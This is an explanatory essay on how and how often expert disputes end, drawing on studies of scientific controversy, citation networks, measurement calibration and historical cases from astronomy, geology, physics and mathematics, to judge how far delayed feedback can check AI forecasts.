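# Do expert disputes get settled over time, and what does that mean for checking AI claims that take years to verify?

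## What does it mean for an expert dispute to be settled, and how can one count?

People can check much of what an AI system produces almost at once, for example by running code or putting a proof through a proof checker. They have to wait years to check other outputs. Suppose a city council asks an AI system about a rent cap, and the system predicts that in ten years the cap will have left the city with fewer rental homes than it would otherwise have had. Economists may well disagree about the forecast, and no fact available at the time can settle the disagreement.

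People usually hope that time will settle expert disputes, and sometimes it does. Experts once argued over whether smoking causes cancer, and they no longer do. In ten years, the council will know how many homes the city has, other cities will have tried their own caps, and researchers may have better methods. But even in this simple case, the council will never observe how many homes the city would have had without the cap. Economists will have to agree on an estimate, so checking the forecast will again mean settling a dispute among experts. How far anyone can rely on time to check AI therefore depends on how many such disputes end with an answer, how long that takes, and how many end in some other way.

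Oversight is how people judge and correct an AI system's outputs and train the system. Delayed feedback is information about whether an output was right that arrives long after the system produced the output or people used it. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria of success, and reasonable experts may disagree on it. Delay and fuzziness are separate problems. A prediction of an eclipse in 2090 involves a long delay but isn't fuzzy. Judging the quality of an essay is fuzzy, and waiting until 2090 wouldn't make it less so. The rent forecast has a long delay and some fuzziness, and it would be much fuzzier if the council had asked whether the cap was a good policy.

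An expert dispute is a sustained disagreement among qualified people over a question they believe has an answer. It reaches a settled verdict when almost all the relevant experts accept one answer, including most of those who once opposed it. This last condition excludes cases where a field becomes unanimous only because one side retired. A settled verdict may still be wrong, since the definition concerns what experts accept. Closure is a broader term for the end of active dispute for any reason, whether evidence, a vote, authority, lost interest or the death of the participants.

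### How disputes end

Vallverdú (2005), in *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?*, traces the study of how scientific disputes end to a project that ran in the United States from 1978 to 1982 and involved more than thirty scholars. Its final product was *Scientific Controversies* (Engelhardt and Caplan, 1987), a book of essays on four public disputes: whether Laetrile, a substance sold as a cancer cure, works; whether homosexuality is a disease; how safe a workplace has to be; and whether nuclear energy is worth having. Ethical, economic and political interests shaped all four, so the editors wanted to distinguish the ways a dispute can end. Some end by negotiation, some through a political process, and some by an appeal to facts and observations.

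Engelhardt used "closure" for any conclusion, ending or resolution of a controversy. Tom Beauchamp's chapter in the same book, *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), points out that the word then covers both controversies that end in a final resolution and those that end short of resolution or truth. Beauchamp distinguished five senses of the word, and in all of them closure is an outcome, which one can record without knowing how it came about.

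The philosopher Ernan McMullin distinguished three ways a scientific controversy can end, and this is the distinction that matters most for counting settled disputes. In Vallverdú's summary, McMullin held that a controversy exists only if substantial parts of the scientific community see merit in both sides of a public disagreement. It is a historical event with a place and a date, so its length can be measured. In resolution, epistemic factors (evidence and argument) decide the matter. In closure, a term McMullin used more narrowly than Engelhardt, non-epistemic factors such as politics, ethics or a new law end it. In abandonment, the participants stop pursuing it. For rent caps, resolution would mean that economists converge on an estimate because the evidence leaves them little choice. Closure would mean that a court rules against all caps and the argument then dies away. Abandonment would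 mean that cities and economists lose interest in caps, leaving the question as open as before.

It is often hard to say which of these has happened. Brian Martin and Evelleen Richards, whose survey of the field Vallverdú cites, classed Engelhardt and Caplan's approach as "positivist": it treats the line between scientific and social factors as obvious and gives no method for drawing it. That seems a fair complaint. An observer can usually tell that an argument has stopped, and even what most experts now believe, well before anyone agrees on why. A count can avoid much of the quarrel by recording where the experts ended up and leaving the causes for separate study. Four outcomes are then enough:

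- Verdict: the experts accept one answer almost unanimously, in the sense defined above.
- Partial or split verdict: the experts settle only part of the question, or the dispute reaches closure without a settled verdict, for example because people stop arguing while they still hold different answers.
- Still open: at the date of observation the dispute has neither a verdict nor closure.
- Concept abandoned: experts stop using a term in the question, or redefine or split it so far that nobody can answer the old question as asked, as happened to questions about phlogiston in chemistry.

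McMullin uses "abandonment" for disputes that end because people lose interest in the question. Somebody may take up such a question again, so these disputes belong with the split verdicts. Abandoning a concept is different because it leaves no question to take up.

It is also hard to decide what counts as one dispute. Vallverdú, who studied the long argument over the toxicity of saccharin, thinks controversies rarely occur alone, and writes of "fields of controversies" in which scientists, official assessors, politicians and citizens argue over related questions at the same time. The largest of these fields have no single ending. An observer who counts saccharin as one dispute may wait indefinitely for a verdict. Another, who counts separately whether it causes tumours in rats, whether it does so in people and whether regulators should ban it, could record one question as settled and the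 next as open. Both ways of counting are valid, but they will give different figures for the share of disputes that get settled.

### Why famous disputes make a poor sample

Most lists of well-known disputes would make settlement look more common than it is. Compiling such a list and checking how each dispute ended would be the easiest way to study endings, but textbooks present disputes as background to an answer and have no reason to include those that faded without one.

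Popular lists are even more selective. In *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (2017), the blogger Scott Alexander checked the first ten entries on a widely shared list of scientific mavericks whose colleagues ridiculed them before they turned out to be right. He was not "too impressed" overall. Even a perfectly accurate list of this kind would be useless for estimating a rate, because it leaves out every ridiculed scientist who was wrong and every dispute still running.

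Scholars of public controversy have nearly the opposite impression. In their survey, Martin and Richards describe public confrontations between experts as usually protracted and unresolved. Their cases are also selected, because a disagreement that specialists clear up in a year or two seldom becomes a public confrontation, and nobody writes a sociological case study of it.

The disputes that occupy scientists may be unknown to outsiders. Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Disagreement in the Scientific Literature*, searched millions of articles for sentences that signal disagreement. Many of the papers that drew the most such sentences concern one long-running question in geology, the formation of the North China Craton, an ancient block of the Earth's crust. Another paper high on the list is a review that scientists cite for the controversy over whether "lipid rafts"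 exist in cells. A fairer sample would include disputes according to a rule that ignores how they ended, such as taking every controversy that a given handbook mentions in a given year. Lists that cover one field, such as the psychologist Anthony Greenwald's list of controversies in psychology, come closer to this than the textbook canon does.

### Ten invented disputes

Even a fair sample includes disputes that are still open when the study ends. Researchers know only that these disputes will last longer than they have so far. Statisticians call this censoring, and it also occurs in medical trials whenever some patients are still alive at the end. Leaving out the open disputes makes disputes look shorter than they are, because long disputes are the most likely to still be open. Treating an open dispute's current age as its final length has the same effect.

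Disputes that end because their concepts were abandoned should be counted separately from open disputes. An open dispute may still reach a verdict, which is impossible once the question's terms have lost their meaning. Abandonment is what statisticians call a competing risk, an outcome that prevents the one being studied. In a study of deaths from heart disease, for example, a patient who dies of cancer should not be treated as someone who might still die of heart disease.

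Even a small example shows the difference. The ten disputes below are made up. "Years" means the time from the start of the dispute to its end, or to the end of the study if the dispute is still open.

| Dispute | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Verdict |
| B | 8 | Concept abandoned |
| C | 12 | Verdict |
| D | 15 | Partial or split verdict |
| E | 20 | Still open |
| F | 25 | Verdict |
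| G | 30 | Concept abandoned |
| H | 35 | Still open |
| I | 40 | Verdict |
| J | 60 | Still open |

The share of these disputes that experts settled depends on how one counts. Four of the ten have a verdict, which gives 40%. Counting only the seven that are over gives 57%, or 71% if a partial verdict is enough. Also excluding the abandoned questions, on the grounds that they were never proper questions, leaves only A, C, D, F and I, and the share becomes 100% if the partial verdict counts.

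None of these figures accounts for time. One way to do so is to choose a period for which the observer has complete information. Twenty years works here, because each of the ten disputes had either ended or reached its twentieth year by the end of the study. Only two of the ten, A and C (20%), had a verdict within that period.

Counts over longer periods have to account for the disputes that are still open. A standard method, simple enough to do by hand, starts by giving each dispute an equal weight, here 10%. When observation of an open dispute stops, the method divides its weight equally among the disputes that lasted longer, on the assumption that it would have turned out as they did. E was still open at 20 years, so its 10% is split among F, G, H, I and J, raising each to 12%. H was still open at 35 years, so its 12% is split between I and J, raising each to 18%. No dispute lasted longer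 than J, so J keeps its weight and counts as open. The verdicts within forty years come to 10 + 10 + 12 + 18, or 50%. Abandoned concepts account for 22%, the partial verdict for 10%, and J for the remaining 18%.

Now suppose the observer treats the two abandoned questions as still open, passing on B's weight at year 8 and G's at year 30. The same arithmetic then gives 62% as the share with a verdict within forty years. This figure is 12 points higher because it credits verdicts to the abandoned questions.

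| How the observer counts | Share "settled" |
|---|---|
| Verdicts within 20 years | 20% |
| Verdicts among all ten | 40% |
| Verdicts within 40 years, abandonment as a rival outcome | 50% |
| Verdicts among disputes that are over | 57% |
| Verdicts within 40 years, abandonment as a long wait | 62% |
| Full or partial verdicts among disputes that are over | 71% |
| The same, without the abandoned questions | 100% |

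Estimates of how long disputes last are just as sensitive to the counting method. The four disputes that reached a verdict took 20.5 years on average, but this understates the wait because it leaves out the three open disputes, which have already lasted 38 years on average. By the better method, the share with a verdict reaches one half only in year 40. That method assumes that open disputes will follow the same pattern as older ones, which may be false if a new instrument or source of data has since become available. With so few cases, dispute I alone also supplies 18 of the 50 percentage points.

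For oversight, the important distinction is between getting an answer late and never getting one. The people who train an AI system can at least look for ways to work around a forty-year wait to check its forecast. But if economists redefine the forecast's terms during that wait, the original claim will never be settled.

### Divisions in citation networks

In the made-up table, every outcome was already labelled. In a real dispute, someone has to decide whether the experts now agree, and the people best qualified to decide often took part in the dispute. Some researchers have therefore tried to judge the state of a dispute from the published papers alone.

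Shwed and Bearman (2010), in *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, started from what the sociologist Bruno Latour called a black box, a finding that scientists build on without reopening it. A page from Boston University gives the double helix as an example. Linus Pauling once proposed a triple helix for DNA, but since geneticists accepted the double helix, questioning it means going back over old work. Shwed and Bearman reasoned that citation patterns should show when a finding becomes a black box. They collected the papers on an issue, linked those that cite one another, and used an algorithm to divide the network into communities with many links inside them and few between them. As consensus forms, these divisions should matter less to the network's overall structure.

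The usual measure of such division is modularity. For a network with L links, it is

Q = Σ [ l/L − (d/2L)² ],

where the sum runs over the communities, l is the number of links inside a community, and d is the number of link ends attached to its papers. The first term is the share of all links that fall inside the community, and the second is the share one would expect if the links fell at random. Take two equal camps of papers. If they never cite each other, each camp holds half of the links and Q is (1/2 − 1/4) + (1/2 − 1/4), or 0.5. If half of all citations cross from one camp to the other, each holds only a quarter of the links inside it, and Q falls to zero.

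According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, the study covered six claims that scientists now regard as facts, including that smoking causes cancer and that coffee does not. It then applied the same analysis to two claims that were contested at the time, on mobile phones and cancer and on vaccines and autism. A later article, *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (Shwed and Bearman, 2012), described three patterns. In a spiral, answers come quickly and generate new questions in new areas, as in climate research. In a cycle, research stagnates around old questions, as smoking research did in the 1950s. In a flat pattern, scientists keep responding to irrelevant criticism from outside, as in the work on autism and vaccines.

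The Conversation's *Exxon climate revelations are just part of a long history* compares the climate and smoking cases. On climate, the network method indicated agreement on the human cause by the early 1990s, after which research narrowed to questions such as how clouds behave. The writers' own analysis of climate papers from 1991 to 2011 also found a strong consensus at the start of that period, which gives the network method some support. On smoking, debate in the journals grew and subsided for decades before a firm consensus formed.

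The tobacco industry paid for part of that delay. In *Inventing conflicts of interest*, the historian Allan Brandt describes how the industry, faced in the 1950s with compelling peer-reviewed evidence of harm, set out to create a scientific controversy by giving academics a financial stake in it. According to The Conversation, the industry also paid for biased but publishable studies. Researchers can easily design a smoking study that finds no significant effect, and its flaws are hard to prove. The fossil fuel industry had less opportunity to do this and put more of its effort into public relations. The smoking dispute was eventually settled, which supports the hope that time settles disputes. But it also shows that an interested party can prolong a dispute, and a method based on citations will include the years of delay the industry paid for in its count.

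Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting communities through network data*, objected that Shwed and Bearman had treated every citation as a friendly link, though scientists also cite work to attack it. They found that counting a small proportion of links as negative, a proportion common in science, changed the communities significantly. Without that correction, they argued, the communities are specialised subfields rather than opposed camps. They also doubted that a missing citation signals disagreement, since most scientists who don't cite each other just work on different things.

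Shwed and Bearman replied that the critics had misunderstood the role of communities in the procedure. They said that labelling citations as positive or negative takes expert judgement, which their method was meant to avoid because the experts may be partisans.

The reply explains why they refused the correction, but it doesn't show that the communities are opposing camps, and other results favour the critics on that point. *Community Structure of the Physical Review Citation Network* (2009) reports a modularity of 0.543 for a large body of physics papers, against 0.18 to 0.25 for versions of the network with randomly rewired links, so the division is real. But the communities have names like "charge density waves" and "Hubbard model", which are topics in the physics of electrons in solids, and the physicists who work on one aren't in dispute with those who work on the other. Shwed and Bearman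 could answer that they studied change over time on a single issue, where the absolute level matters less. But change over time is also hard to interpret. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* followed articles in two HIV/AIDS journals from 1988 to 2008, while the field advanced rapidly, and found that modularity generally rose. It then dropped sharply once the journals began to print discipline-like labels on their articles, though that editorial decision settled no scientific question.

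Modularity can depend on the analyst's choices too. *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (2026) links papers that later authors cite together. In one field, modularity ranged from 0.54 to 0.90 depending on how many joint citations the analyst required for a link, though in another it stayed between 0.53 and 0.57. As the title indicates, modularity can also fall because a new research area is forming, without any dispute ending.

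Agreement across a citation network doesn't guarantee that a claim is sound either. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), Greenberg mapped 242 papers that discuss the belief that, in one muscle disease, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease is produced in patients' muscles and injures them. He examined how selective citing, repetition and invention can give such a claim authority that the data do not support.

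### Sentences that signal disagreement

Lamers and colleagues searched about 145 million sentences that contain a citation, all from articles in Elsevier journals, for signs of disagreement. Their 65 search queries used thirteen groups of terms such as "controversy", "debate" and "no consensus", alone or close to words such as "studies" or "results". For nearly every query, they drew 50 sentences at random, and two of the seven authors judged whether each one expressed disagreement between scientists, without seeing the rest of the article. The two judges agreed 85.5% of the time. The team kept the 23 queries for which both judges had accepted at least 80% of the sample.

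These queries matched 0.31% of citing sentences. The share was highest in the social sciences and humanities, at 0.61%, followed by biomedical and health sciences at 0.41%, life and earth sciences at 0.29%, physical sciences and engineering at 0.15%, and mathematics and computer science at 0.06%. The overall rate barely changed between 2000 and 2015, but it fell from one sentence in 529 to one in 809 in physical sciences and engineering, and rose slightly in the biomedical and the life and earth sciences.

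The low overall figure is a poor measure of how much scientists disagree, because Lamers and colleagues kept only precise queries and knowingly missed many disagreements. They cite other studies that found 0.8% of citations to be "disputing" and 2.4% of references to be negative. They regard the comparison between fields as the stronger result, but it also calls for some caution. Their method misses disagreement that authors voice at conferences, in books or without a citation, and it produces false positives, including research on ethnic conflict, classroom debates and a geologist named Debat. Fields also differ in how they present arguments, and scholars in many of the humanities habitually frame theirs as attacks on earlier ones.

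The method has a bigger limitation for studying how disputes end. It counts sentences, and a single dispute can produce a handful of them or thousands. The count doesn't show when a dispute began, or whether or how it ended. The fall in physics might mean that physicists settled their disputes, but they could equally have lost interest in some questions or dropped the concepts behind them.

Counting words of agreement does not easily solve this problem. Kedrick, Levitskaya and Funk (2022), in *Conceptual structure and the growth of scientific knowledge*, counted such words in 3,226 physics abstracts that comment on earlier work. One of their examples is a sentence about simulations "in excellent agreement with experimental observations", which means that two sets of results match, not that physicists as a group have accepted an answer.

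The sentence counts do give a rough idea of where to expect disagreement. Within every broad field, Lamers and colleagues found more disagreement on socially oriented topics, such as health policy within biomedicine and transport within mathematics and computer science. They also found more in parts of geology and palaeontology, where researchers cannot easily run experiments and have to argue from a limited record. The rent forecast has both features, since it concerns a social question and the city cannot rerun the decade without the cap.

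## How long do disputes last in physics, earth science and mathematics?

Physicists, earth scientists and mathematicians agree more often than most experts do on what would count as a test of a claim, so their disputes should be among the most likely to be settled over time. In each of the four disputes below, most experts came to accept one answer, which took between less than ten years and 150 years. All four are famous, so they can't show how often disputes get settled, but they do show how long it can take and how it happens. The dates of acceptance are rough, since the older disputes predate surveys of expert opinion.

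| Dispute | Began | Most experts convinced | Direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the earth move round the sun? | 1543 | about 1700 | 1729 and 1838 |
| Do the continents move? | 1912 | about 1968 | 1980s |
| Are spiral nebulae separate galaxies? | about 1917 | 1925 | 1925 |
| Is the Hubble constant near 50 or near 100? | mid-1970s | about 2001 (near 70) | 1990s |

### Experts who didn't wait for the test

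When Copernicus published his sun-centred system in 1543, astronomers already knew how to test it. If the earth circles the sun, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over the year, an effect called parallax. Nobody could see any shift, and Copernicans answered that the stars were too far away for it to be visible. Stars look like small discs to the naked eye, and the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe worked out that at such a distance they would have to be enormously larger than the sun to look that size. Brahe's own system, in which the sun circled the earth and the other planets circled the sun, predicted no parallax and did not require giant stars.

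In 1610 Galileo saw that Venus has phases like the moon's. This ruled out Ptolemy's ancient system, but it fitted both Brahe's system and Copernicus's. Less direct evidence persuaded most astronomers by about 1700 that the earth moves. Kepler's elliptical orbits predicted the planets' positions much better than earlier methods, and in 1687 Newton explained those orbits with laws under which a massive sun could not circle a small earth. James Bradley reported the first direct evidence in 1729. While looking for parallax, he had found a different yearly shift in the stars' positions, which arises because the earth's speed is a small but measurable fraction of the speed of light. Friedrich Bessel first measured parallax in 1838. The shift was about a third of an arcsecond, the apparent width of a small coin 13 kilometres away, and the stellar discs that had misled Brahe were an optical effect.

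For almost three centuries, the agreed test favoured the wrong side because the instruments were too weak. Anyone who graded astronomers by that test in 1600 would have marked the Copernicans wrong.

The dispute over continental drift followed a similar course. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single land mass, and pointed to matching coastlines, fossils and rock formations on both sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists rejected the idea, largely because nobody knew of a force strong enough to move a continent. Wegener also tried to measure the movement directly, and concluded from longitude measurements that Greenland was moving away from Europe by many metres a year. The true rate is about two centimetres a year, so his result came from measurement error.

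The evidence that persuaded geologists came from the sea floor. Molten rock that rises at a mid-ocean ridge records the direction of the earth's magnetic field as it cools, and the field reverses from time to time. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews argued that if the sea floor spreads outwards from the ridges, it should carry the same pattern of magnetic stripes on both sides. Few geologists took much notice until 1966, when a survey of a ridge in the South Pacific showed an almost perfectly symmetrical pattern. By about 1968 most earth scientists had accepted that the continents move, including many who had opposed the idea a few years earlier. The prominent geophysicist Harold Jeffreys rejected it until his death in 1989, by which time scientists had measured the movement directly with radio telescopes and lasers.

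The dispute over continental drift lasted about 56 years, but general acceptance came only about five years after Vine and Matthews's prediction. Most of the wait was for instruments that could survey the sea floor, and the debates of the 1920s did little to shorten it. Wegener died in 1930, and many of his original critics had also died before the 1960s.

### The wrong favourite

The dispute over galaxies shows why, despite these two cases, it is risky to rely too early on expert opinion in place of a test that nobody can yet carry out. In 1920 the astronomers Harlow Shapley and Heber Curtis publicly debated the nature of spiral nebulae, fuzzy patches of light such as Andromeda. Shapley thought they were fairly small clouds near the Milky Way, and Curtis thought they were "island universes" millions of light-years away. According to Nautilus' *Public, Pointed Scientific Spats—Feature, Not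 Bug* (2014), most people thought Shapley had won. He was more famous and had the less extravagant position.

Shapley also had good arguments. Astronomers had seen exploding stars in Andromeda, and if Andromeda was as distant as Curtis supposed, those explosions must have been far brighter than any then known. Other observers had reported that the spirals visibly rotated over a few years, which would be impossible in objects of that size. But some of the explosions were supernovae, a brighter class that astronomers had not yet recognised, and the reports of rotation were mistaken.

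Astronomers already had a way to settle the question. In 1912 Henrietta Leavitt had found that certain pulsating stars, the Cepheids, brighten and dim over a period that depends on their true brightness. An astronomer can use the period to work out a star's true brightness, then calculate its distance from how bright it looks. Edwin Hubble found Cepheids in Andromeda and announced the result in 1925. His first distance, about 900,000 light-years, was less than half the modern figure of 2.5 million, but it put Andromeda far outside the Milky Way, and Shapley conceded. According to Nautilus, each side had been partly right. Shapley's map of the Milky Way had correctly placed the sun tens of thousands of light-years from the centre.

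In this case, opinion changed at almost the same time as the decisive test. Both sides understood what the distance would imply, and the measurement could have been well off without changing the conclusion. But an AI system trained on the prevailing expert view in 1920 would have learned the wrong answer only five years before the evidence arrived.

Other disputes end faster still, and one in cosmology lasted less than a year. In March 2014 the BICEP2 project announced that it had detected traces of inflation, a burst of rapid expansion in the early universe. Critics suspected that the signal came from interstellar dust. In August 2014 the magazine Nautilus expected data from the Planck satellite to resolve the matter, and early in 2015 a joint analysis by the BICEP2 and Planck teams showed that dust could account for the signal.

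### From a factor of two to eight per cent

The Hubble constant describes how fast the universe is expanding. It is the speed at which galaxies recede per unit of distance, in kilometres per second per megaparsec (3.26 million light-years). Hubble's 1929 value of about 500 implied that the universe was about two billion years old, younger than some rocks on Earth.

By the late 1970s estimates of the Hubble constant had fallen, but specialists were split. Allan Sandage and Gustav Tammann put it near 50, Gérard de Vaucouleurs near 100. Each side gave a margin of error of roughly 10 to 15 per cent, so their ranges didn't overlap. They disagreed about the chain of steps by which astronomers work outwards from nearby stars to distant galaxies, where a small error at one step affects all the later ones. The Hubble Space Telescope, launched in 1990, could pick out Cepheids in much more distant galaxies.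 In 2001 the team that used it to measure the constant published a value of 72, with an uncertainty of 8, which meant both camps had been wrong by more than their stated margins.

Whether this dispute was settled depends on who had to agree. Most astronomers accepted a value near 70, but de Vaucouleurs had died in 1995, and Sandage was still defending a value near 62 in 2006.

More precise measurements settled that dispute but revealed a smaller disagreement over the universe's expansion rate. In 2018 the Planck team inferred a value of 67.4, with an uncertainty of 0.5, from the faint radiation left over from the early universe. In 2022 a team that used Cepheids and supernovae reported 73.0, with an uncertainty of 1.0. The two values are only about 8% apart, but that is five times their combined uncertainty. By 2025 astronomers had not agreed whether the cause was an unrecognised error in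 one of the methods or a gap in the standard theory of the universe.

### How confident physicists are before a verdict

The margins of error in the Hubble dispute were not unusually bad. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, first published in 1986) compared early and late measurements of quantities such as the speed of light and the mass of the electron. One of its examples is Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge, which was off by 0.6%, or three times its stated standard deviation, because he had used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. The error was discovered fifteen years later. In another example, six measurements of a quantity in particle physics made before 1973 agreed reasonably well, but later, more accurate ones differed from their average by about seven standard deviations. Nobody could find the fault in the earlier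 experiments.

Henrion and Fischhoff counted how often a new result differed from the old one by more than 2.3 times the old standard deviation. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) explains that this should happen about 2% of the time if the old error bars are right. The actual rate varied between about 10% and 40%.

The 2% benchmark is a little too strict, because it is calculated as if the new measurement had no error. In a much larger study, *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016), new measurements of constants were typically 1.8 times as precise as the best earlier ones. A rough correction based on that figure would raise the expected share of surprises to about 4%, still well below 10%.

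Bailey collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and divided the difference between each pair of results by their combined uncertainty. For physical constants, 22% of pairs differed by more than two standard uncertainties, against an expected 5%. Almost 8% differed by more than five, which should happen less than once in a million comparisons. The sample for constants was small, with 320 measurements of seven quantities, and the notoriously variable results for Newton's gravitational constant strongly affected it. But nuclear and particle physics, with thousands of measurements each, also had three times the expected number of differences above two standard uncertainties.

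Agreement among experts can also be partly an illusion. In Bailey's data, physics results published closer together in time were more alike. Physicists look hard for a mistake when they get an unexpected value, but may stop looking when they get the one they expected. Between 1935 and 1941, measurements of the speed of light converged, and an outside observer would have thought the value was settled, but it was about 17 kilometres per second below the modern figure.

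Some experts judge their own uncertainty well. Hammitt and Shlyakhter cite weather forecasters, who make many similar forecasts and soon learn whether they were right. Projections of population and energy use are at the other extreme. Hammitt and Shlyakhter estimate that nearly half of the real outcomes fall more than two stated standard deviations from the projection, compared with about a quarter for physical measurements. The council's rent forecast from the previous section is much more like the energy projections than like weather forecasts. If developers had trained the AI system to express as much confidence as economists do, it would probably be too confident.

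Still, waiting helps in physics. According to Bailey, measurement uncertainty in nuclear and particle physics halves about every 15 years, and the uncertainty of the physical constants falls twice as fast. A physicist who doubts a new result can therefore expect a better measurement within their career.

### A century without a verdict on quantum mechanics

Better measurements can't settle a dispute if the rival answers predict the same results. This is roughly the case in quantum mechanics, the theory of matter and light at very small scales that physicists worked out in the 1920s. The theory describes a particle by a wavefunction, which physicists use to calculate the probability of each result of a measurement. They agree on how to do the calculation, and the predictions are extremely accurate, but they have never agreed on what the wavefunction implies about the world before anyone makes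 a measurement.

In 2025 the journal *Nature* e-mailed more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics, invited the participants in a centenary conference as well, and received more than 1,100 replies. Scientific American's *Physicists Can’t Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reprints the journal's report. These were the most popular answers to the question of which interpretation is best:

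| Interpretation | Main idea | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | A particle has no definite properties until someone measures it | 36% |
| Epistemic | The theory describes what observers know | 17% |
| Many worlds | Every possible outcome happens, in separate branches of the universe | 15% |
| Pilot wave | Particles always have definite positions, and a wave guides them | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | The wavefunction sometimes collapses by itself | 4% |
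| Relational | Quantum states describe relations between systems | 4% |

The respondents were just as divided on narrower questions. When asked whether there is a boundary between quantum objects and ordinary ones, 45% said yes and 45% said no. Only 20% of those who had done research on the foundations of the theory chose the Copenhagen view. The most specialised experts therefore differ from their colleagues, but they haven't agreed on another answer.

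Fewer than one in ten of those invited replied, and they may care more about the question than other physicists do. Science News' *Poll of quantum physicists shows agreement, disagreement and something in between* describes an earlier poll by three physicists, in which many worlds got 18% of the vote and the pilot-wave theory got none. The two samples are too different to reveal a trend. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) breaks *Nature*'s results down by career stage and finds a mixture of views in every generation, so the retirement of one view's supporters is unlikely to end the dispute.

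Part of the original dispute was answered. Einstein had hoped for a theory in which particles have definite properties at all times and only their immediate surroundings can influence them. In 1964 John Bell showed that any theory of this kind must disagree with quantum mechanics about certain measurements on pairs of particles. Experiments since the 1970s have gone against such theories, and by 2015 physicists had closed the main loopholes. Bell's argument was the decisive step, because it showed that the two sides of what had looked like a philosophical question made different predictions. In the survey, 58% of respondents expected experiments to help decide between the remaining interpretations.

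Only 24% of the physicists thought their favoured interpretation was correct, and the others regarded it as adequate or as a useful tool. Almost half (48%) said it was meaningless to ask whether an unobserved electron passes through both of two slits in a screen. An AI system that answers questions about quantum mechanics can therefore get immediate and reliable feedback on its calculations, but it has no foreseeable way to get feedback on its choice of interpretation.

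### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Mathematicians seldom disagree for long about whether something has been proved, but their questions can stay open for centuries. An open question differs from a dispute, in which experts already hold conflicting answers. Before November 2026, nobody knew whether the Riemann hypothesis was true, and mathematicians agreed that nobody knew and agreed on what would settle it.

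Feedback on an unsolved problem is delayed mostly because no one has an answer to check yet, whereas in a dispute people have proposed answers and must wait for them to be checked.

Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimates how long mathematical problems stay open. Researchers for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, listed conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. They applied the standard method for incomplete data that the previous section used on ten invented disputes. The results fitted a curve with a half-life of 117 years, meaning that half of all conjectures are still open 117 years after someone poses them. On that curve, mathematicians solve 11% of conjectures within 20 years and 45% within a century. The curve also implies that an open conjecture has about a 0.6% chance of being solved in any one year,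 however long it has been open.

The sample contains only conjectures that people remember. Bergal notes that mathematicians may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, which would make the wait for a solution look too short. Bergal also notes that problems may become famous because they are very hard, which would make the wait look too long. The curve also describes a period when human mathematicians did the work.

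Checking proofs also used to take time. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1993, but a referee's questions exposed a gap, which he and Richard Taylor repaired in 1994. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After several years the referees were only 99% certain it was correct, and Hales and a large team then worked until 2014 to produce a version that a computer could check completely. Mathematicians have also accepted proofs that were wrong. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the error.

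In 2026 AI systems shortened both delays. In July an AI model resolved the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller had posed in 1939. The conjecture suggests that a "certain type of mathematical function would also work in reverse" (The Week, *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*). The result came on a Sunday afternoon, and Fortune (2026) reports that others had verified it by the next morning.

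On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, had been open for 167 years. By AI Impacts' curve, 37% of conjectures would still be open at that age. Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The journalist Kai Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof-checkers had confirmed it.

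A proof-checker establishes that each step follows from the definitions and earlier results. People still have to check that the theorem in the computer file is the one they meant (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*), but this is far less work than reading the proof. Two organisations that support the proof-checker Lean endorsed an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news (2026, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*).

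Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but understanding the proof will take longer, and they have hardly begun. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

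The most instructive case of 2026 is a belief that computer scientists had relied on for 27 years without proof. The belief concerns 3-SAT, a problem that can be described with a row of switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and is satisfied if at least one of the three is in its named position. The problem is to determine whether some setting of the switches satisfies every rule. Many practical problems, from chip design to scheduling, can take this form.

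Trying every setting soon becomes hopeless, because each extra switch doubles the number of settings. Ten switches have about a thousand settings, and a few hundred switches have more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Cleverer methods exist, but before October 2026 even the best took time that grew roughly like 1.31^n for n switches. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, of the University of California, San Diego, proposed that exponential growth is unavoidable. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, summarizes the idea as the claim that solving such a problem takes exponential time in the worst case. More exactly, for some number δ greater than zero, no method solves every 3-SAT problem in time 2^(δn). A method that ran in time 2^(n/log n), for example, would refute this, because n/log n eventually falls below δn however small δ is.

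Researchers used the hypothesis to argue that other problems, such as some about networks, are hard too. They showed how to translate any 3-SAT problem into one of these other problems, so a fast enough method for the other problem would also solve 3-SAT faster than the hypothesis allows. A stronger version, SETH, concerns rules that name more than three switches. It holds that as the rules get longer, the time needed approaches the time it takes to try every setting. In 2015 Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk used SETH to argue that no method can compute edit distance, the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one text into another, much faster than the textbook method. Their paper's title includes the condition "unless SETH is false".

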